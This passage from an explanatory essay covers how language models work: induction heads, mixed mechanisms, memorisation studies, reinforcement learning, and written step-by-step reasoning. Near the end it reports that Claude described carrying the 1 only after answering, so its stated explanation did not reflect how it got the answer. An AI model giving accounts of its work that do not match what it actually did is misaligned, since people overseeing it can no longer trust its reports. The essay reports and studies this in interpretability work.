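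Each level would explain a different kind of success. A model with a concept of the bridge can apply what it has learned about it to a new description of the bridge. A model with a principle can solve cases that were not in its training data. The best evidence for the third level comes from a small network trained on one task, but researchers have found that large models also use repeating patterns like the circles for ordinary addition.

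A general method need not involve meaning, though. Many transformers contain a circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. One attention operation marks each token with the token that came before it. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again later, a second operation finds the token marked as following "Michael" and makes "Jordan" a more likely prediction. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so it can work without information about who Jordan is. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the circuit falls short of principled understanding.

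They also find that the three levels coexist with memorised answers and shallow shortcuts, and they call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. For example, when Claude says which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path makes sports in general more likely as answers because the question contains "plays" and "sport", while another makes basketball more likely because it contains Jordan's name.

Sometimes the paths conflict. Researchers found a circuit that checks whether an argument has a valid logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override that circuit. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument with sensible premises. This could explain much of the models' uneven performance, because two similar tasks may activate different mechanisms.

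The mix distinguishes models from people less clearly, because people also judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion sounds true. Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override such shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They support this mainly with philosophy and the history of science, and people may not do this when they shop or do quick sums.

Their claim that models have trouble discovering a new principle after training is also out of date. They gave the ARC grid puzzles as the main test, and three newer models in Beger and colleagues' study solved most of the puzzles they were given, though the models often failed to use the same rule in other ways.

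### Memory, reinforcement learning and written reasoning

Researchers have traced how models do sums and answer short questions, but a long proof or a day of programming involves far more steps. Other explanations may account for much of that work.

One possible explanation for what the models can do is that they have memorised an enormous amount of text. Merullo and colleagues, whose 2025 study Beckmann and Queloz summarise, tried to separate memorised material from more general abilities. They measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing a weight that many texts depend on raises the average sharply, while changing one that matters only for a particular passage barely affects it. When they removed the weights that mattered only for particular passages, the models got worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely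 kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given.

Memorisation therefore explains only part of what models can do. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, although it may have learned every technique in the proof from existing papers. The addition network shows the same limit on a small scale, since memorising sums didn't help it solve new ones.

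Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. It works best when a program can check the result, as with a formal proof or software that has to pass tests. That may be why models are strong at mathematics and programming but less reliable at professional work whose quality is harder to check.

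This explanation and Hinton's can both be true, because reinforcement learning explains how a model acquired an ability and representations explain how it uses that ability. In the addition network, the penalty on large weights helps explain why the network came to rely on the circles, and the circles explain why it adds correctly. Later training does not explain why agreement with vision models levelled off. Koepke and colleagues repeated that test using only models without instruction or reasoning training, and the recent ones still departed from the earlier trend.

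Written reasoning is a more serious alternative explanation for what the models can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before choosing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the next step, much as a person uses pencil and paper. A model could then solve a long problem without its hidden states ever representing the whole problem.

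But the model still has to use its hidden states to process what it has written. In the experiment that transplanted hidden states from step-by-step reasoning, some transplants led to correct answers, so those states carried part of the benefit of the written steps.

Written steps can also play no part in producing the answer. Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so that explanation can't have helped produce the answer. When the steps come first, researchers can test whether they matter by changing one, for example from "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 14", and letting the model continue. If the final answer becomes 94, the model is relying on the written step. If it is still 95, the model either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way.
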